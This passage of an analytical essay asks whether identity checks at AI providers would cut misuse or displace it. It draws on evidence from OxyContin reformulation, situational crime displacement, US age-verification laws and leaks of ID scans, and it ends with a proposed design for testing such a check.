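Powell and Pacula (2021), in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, followed the states until 2017 and found worse results. By then dealers were mixing fentanyl, a much stronger synthetic opioid, into heroin and other drugs, and states that had been more exposed to the change had more overdose deaths in total. A state one standard deviation above the average in earlier OxyContin misuse had 4.7 more deaths per 100,000 in 2017. Treatment records did not show the decline in new addictions that many people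 had hoped a harder-to-abuse pill would bring. Powell and Pacula think the new customers helped the illegal market grow and innovate.

The French share tax looked worst in its first weeks, because investors had rushed to buy beforehand, while the pill looked best in its first years. If identity checks send ordinary customers to AI resellers, the resellers too will have more money to improve their service, and a six-month test would be too short to show the improvement.

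Restricting AI should still turn out better than restricting OxyContin did. Many OxyContin users were addicted and needed a replacement at once, while someone who wants a fake nude picture can lose interest. People who switch to an open-weight model also usually get a weaker tool, whereas heroin was stronger than OxyContin.

### Criminals who give up

Critics used to tell criminologists that if a town made one car park safer, thieves would use another. AI companies now hear the same objection. The best-known review is *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* by Guerette and Bowers, first published in 2009. It covers 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, for example by redesigning a tram stop where robberies are common.

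Researchers had looked for displacement 572 times in the evaluations and found it in 26% of cases. In 27% they found the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell outside the area or type of crime that the project targeted. In 13 studies with enough data to compare, less crime moved to other places, on average, than the projects prevented.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by type.

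| Where displacement might show up | Times examined | Displacement found | Benefit found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another kind of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and wider benefits are about equally common in the totals because of the first row, which covers nearby streets. In the other 300 examinations, evaluators found displacement 28% of the time and a wider benefit 17% of the time. Someone who switches from Claude to an open-weight model changes method rather than place, so the more favourable figures for nearby streets are the wrong ones to use for AI.

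The 26% is how often evaluators found any displacement, not how much crime moved. They could find only what somebody had recorded, and the Center warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

According to the review, professional criminals and people who steal for money tend to look for another opportunity when one is blocked, while opportunists often stop. A casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has hired a guard. The Center also mentions that new identification procedures greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, with no sign that offenders moved to other crimes. This is the closest precedent among these cases for a passport check.

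Distance does less to stop misusers from switching AI providers than to stop traders from switching markets, since every rival provider is a few clicks away. Misusers are more often held back by not knowing which models will help or how to reach them. A measure at one provider may also reduce misuse at others if offenders overestimate how far it reaches. Someone who has to show Anthropic a passport, for example, may wrongly assume that every other provider will ask for one. Investors rarely make that mistake, because governments publish what they tax. Friction therefore looks more promising against casual AI misuse than the financial record suggests, but the evidence gives little reason for optimism about organised crime.

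### Age checks on adult websites

Since 2023, twenty-five American states have required pornography websites to verify that visitors are adults. These laws resemble AI identity checks more than share taxes do, and researchers have measured where the visitors went.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to estimate what searches in each state would have looked like without an age-verification law, based on states that had not passed one. They published their main method in advance. Over the first three months, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%, while searches for XVideos, the largest site that ignored the laws, rose by 48.1%. Searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%. The results hardly changed across 3,200 versions of the analysis. A journal has since published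 the study as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), with the same figures.

These percentages can't be added up, because Google scales each term to its own peak. Google also locates people by internet address, so someone who searches through a VPN isn't counted in the state's figures.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided both problems. They used browsing records from about 550,000 devices whose owners had agreed to tracking, and the records gave each device's home region even if it used a VPN. They compared devices in states where Pornhub shut down with devices in states where it did not. The table covers the 25 most popular adult sites and shows what happened to the time people had spent on the sites that complied.

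| Response | Minutes per device per week | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on complying sites, probably through a VPN | 1.41 | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 21% |

If a VPN counts as another channel, the displaced share is about 80%, higher than any estimate for the French share tax. Avoidance was cheap here, as it is for people who buy resold access to Claude.

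The two studies disagree about how people mainly avoided the checks. Lang and colleagues concluded that people mostly moved to sites without checks, but in the browsing records, VPN use was nearly three times as large as that shift. A researcher who tracked only rival AI models, and not the proxies that resell the original one, could make the same mistake. Britain's House of Lords voted to make VPN providers run age checks after VPN use rose sharply, according to Fortune (2026).

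The 80% figure does not apply directly to AI, for two reasons. In most of these states Pornhub blocked everybody instead of checking ages, so even adults who would have shown a document lost access. Most AI customers can also pass a check if they are willing to, so fewer of them should leave.

The laws were also aimed at children, but neither study could separate children from other users. The browsing data covered only devices owned by adults. Among these owners, 18- to 24-year-olds were less likely to stop than people aged 25 to 44, which suggests that teenagers would get around the laws. But browsing of adult sites on desktop computers fell more in households with children, which suggests the opposite. AI providers have the same problem because they can learn little from a change in total use about the small group a check is meant to stop.

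### What a check reveals

A transaction tax raises the cost of every trade without helping the government identify the harmful ones. An identity check also adds a burden, but it gives the provider information that helps it recognise misusers and enforce bans. A check can therefore be worthwhile even if it deters hardly anyone.

Information collected for identity checks can also leak. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) lists recent leaks from companies that check documents. Hackers took about 70,000 images of government IDs from a contractor of the chat service Discord. Users had submitted the images to dispute an automated estimate of their age. In September 2026, a dark web service offered 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences, reportedly from a company that mainly checks IDs in shops and other physical places.

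Leaks of ID scans hurt the people pictured and may also weaken later identity checks. Resellers already buy identities to open accounts, and a large leak gives them more to choose from. Share taxes never gave traders a means of evasion in this way. A live selfie makes a stolen scan less useful, but not every check requires one.

### How to test a check on AI

The most serious difference between the two fields is in the records of where activity goes. Researchers could follow Chinese speculators from shares into warrants, and American funds from Stockholm to London, but misuse that moves off a monitored model mostly disappears from view. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every computing cluster of around eight advanced chips, which is enough to run one of the largest open-weight models. Scher is writing about a ban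 on AI research, but a hacker's chips would be just as hard to find.

The missing records make friction in AI look better than it is. A useful test would have to look in several places at once:

- Several providers would count misuse attempts by the same definition, starting months before one of them introduces a check. Otherwise a change in how carefully somebody looks could pass for displacement.
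- Researchers would buy access from resellers every week, recording the price, how long accounts last and which model really answers. A higher price would be a sign that the check had made accounts harder to get.
- The provider would introduce the check in some countries first and use similar countries as a comparison. It should sort customers by something more stable than their internet address, which a VPN can change.
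- It would give no notice, so that nobody could open accounts in advance, and the counting would continue for years.

If individual accounts are chosen at random for the check, a misuser who is asked for a passport can open another account and land in the comparison group. The test would then count that person twice, as may have happened with French shares.

The results would still leave some misuse unaccounted for. For example, attempts in the countries with the check might fall from 1,000 a month to 400, while nothing changes in the comparison countries. If 150 of the missing 600 appear at other providers, the remaining 450 have either stopped or moved to places nobody monitors. If every provider catches half of the attempts it receives, 500 succeeded each month before the check, and now 200 succeed at the original provider and 75 at the others. Total successes have fallen if fewer than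 225 of the missing 450 succeed in unmonitored places, but the test can't measure how many do.

Counting harm directly would be better. The studies of OxyContin could detect the move to heroin because death certificates list whichever drugs were involved. The equivalents for AI are victims' reports, computer break-ins and money lost to scams. But few investigators learn whether a criminal used AI, let alone which model, so a change in these figures would be hard to trace to one provider's check.

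Such a test is also less useful for rare kinds of misuse. If a provider detects 400 independent scam attempts a month in each group, the difference between the groups will typically vary by about 28 by chance, so a fall of 60 would probably not be due to chance. If it detects four serious attempts a month in each group, a fall to two could easily be due to chance. The provider could therefore learn whether its check reduces scams, but not whether it reduces attempts to build a biological weapon.
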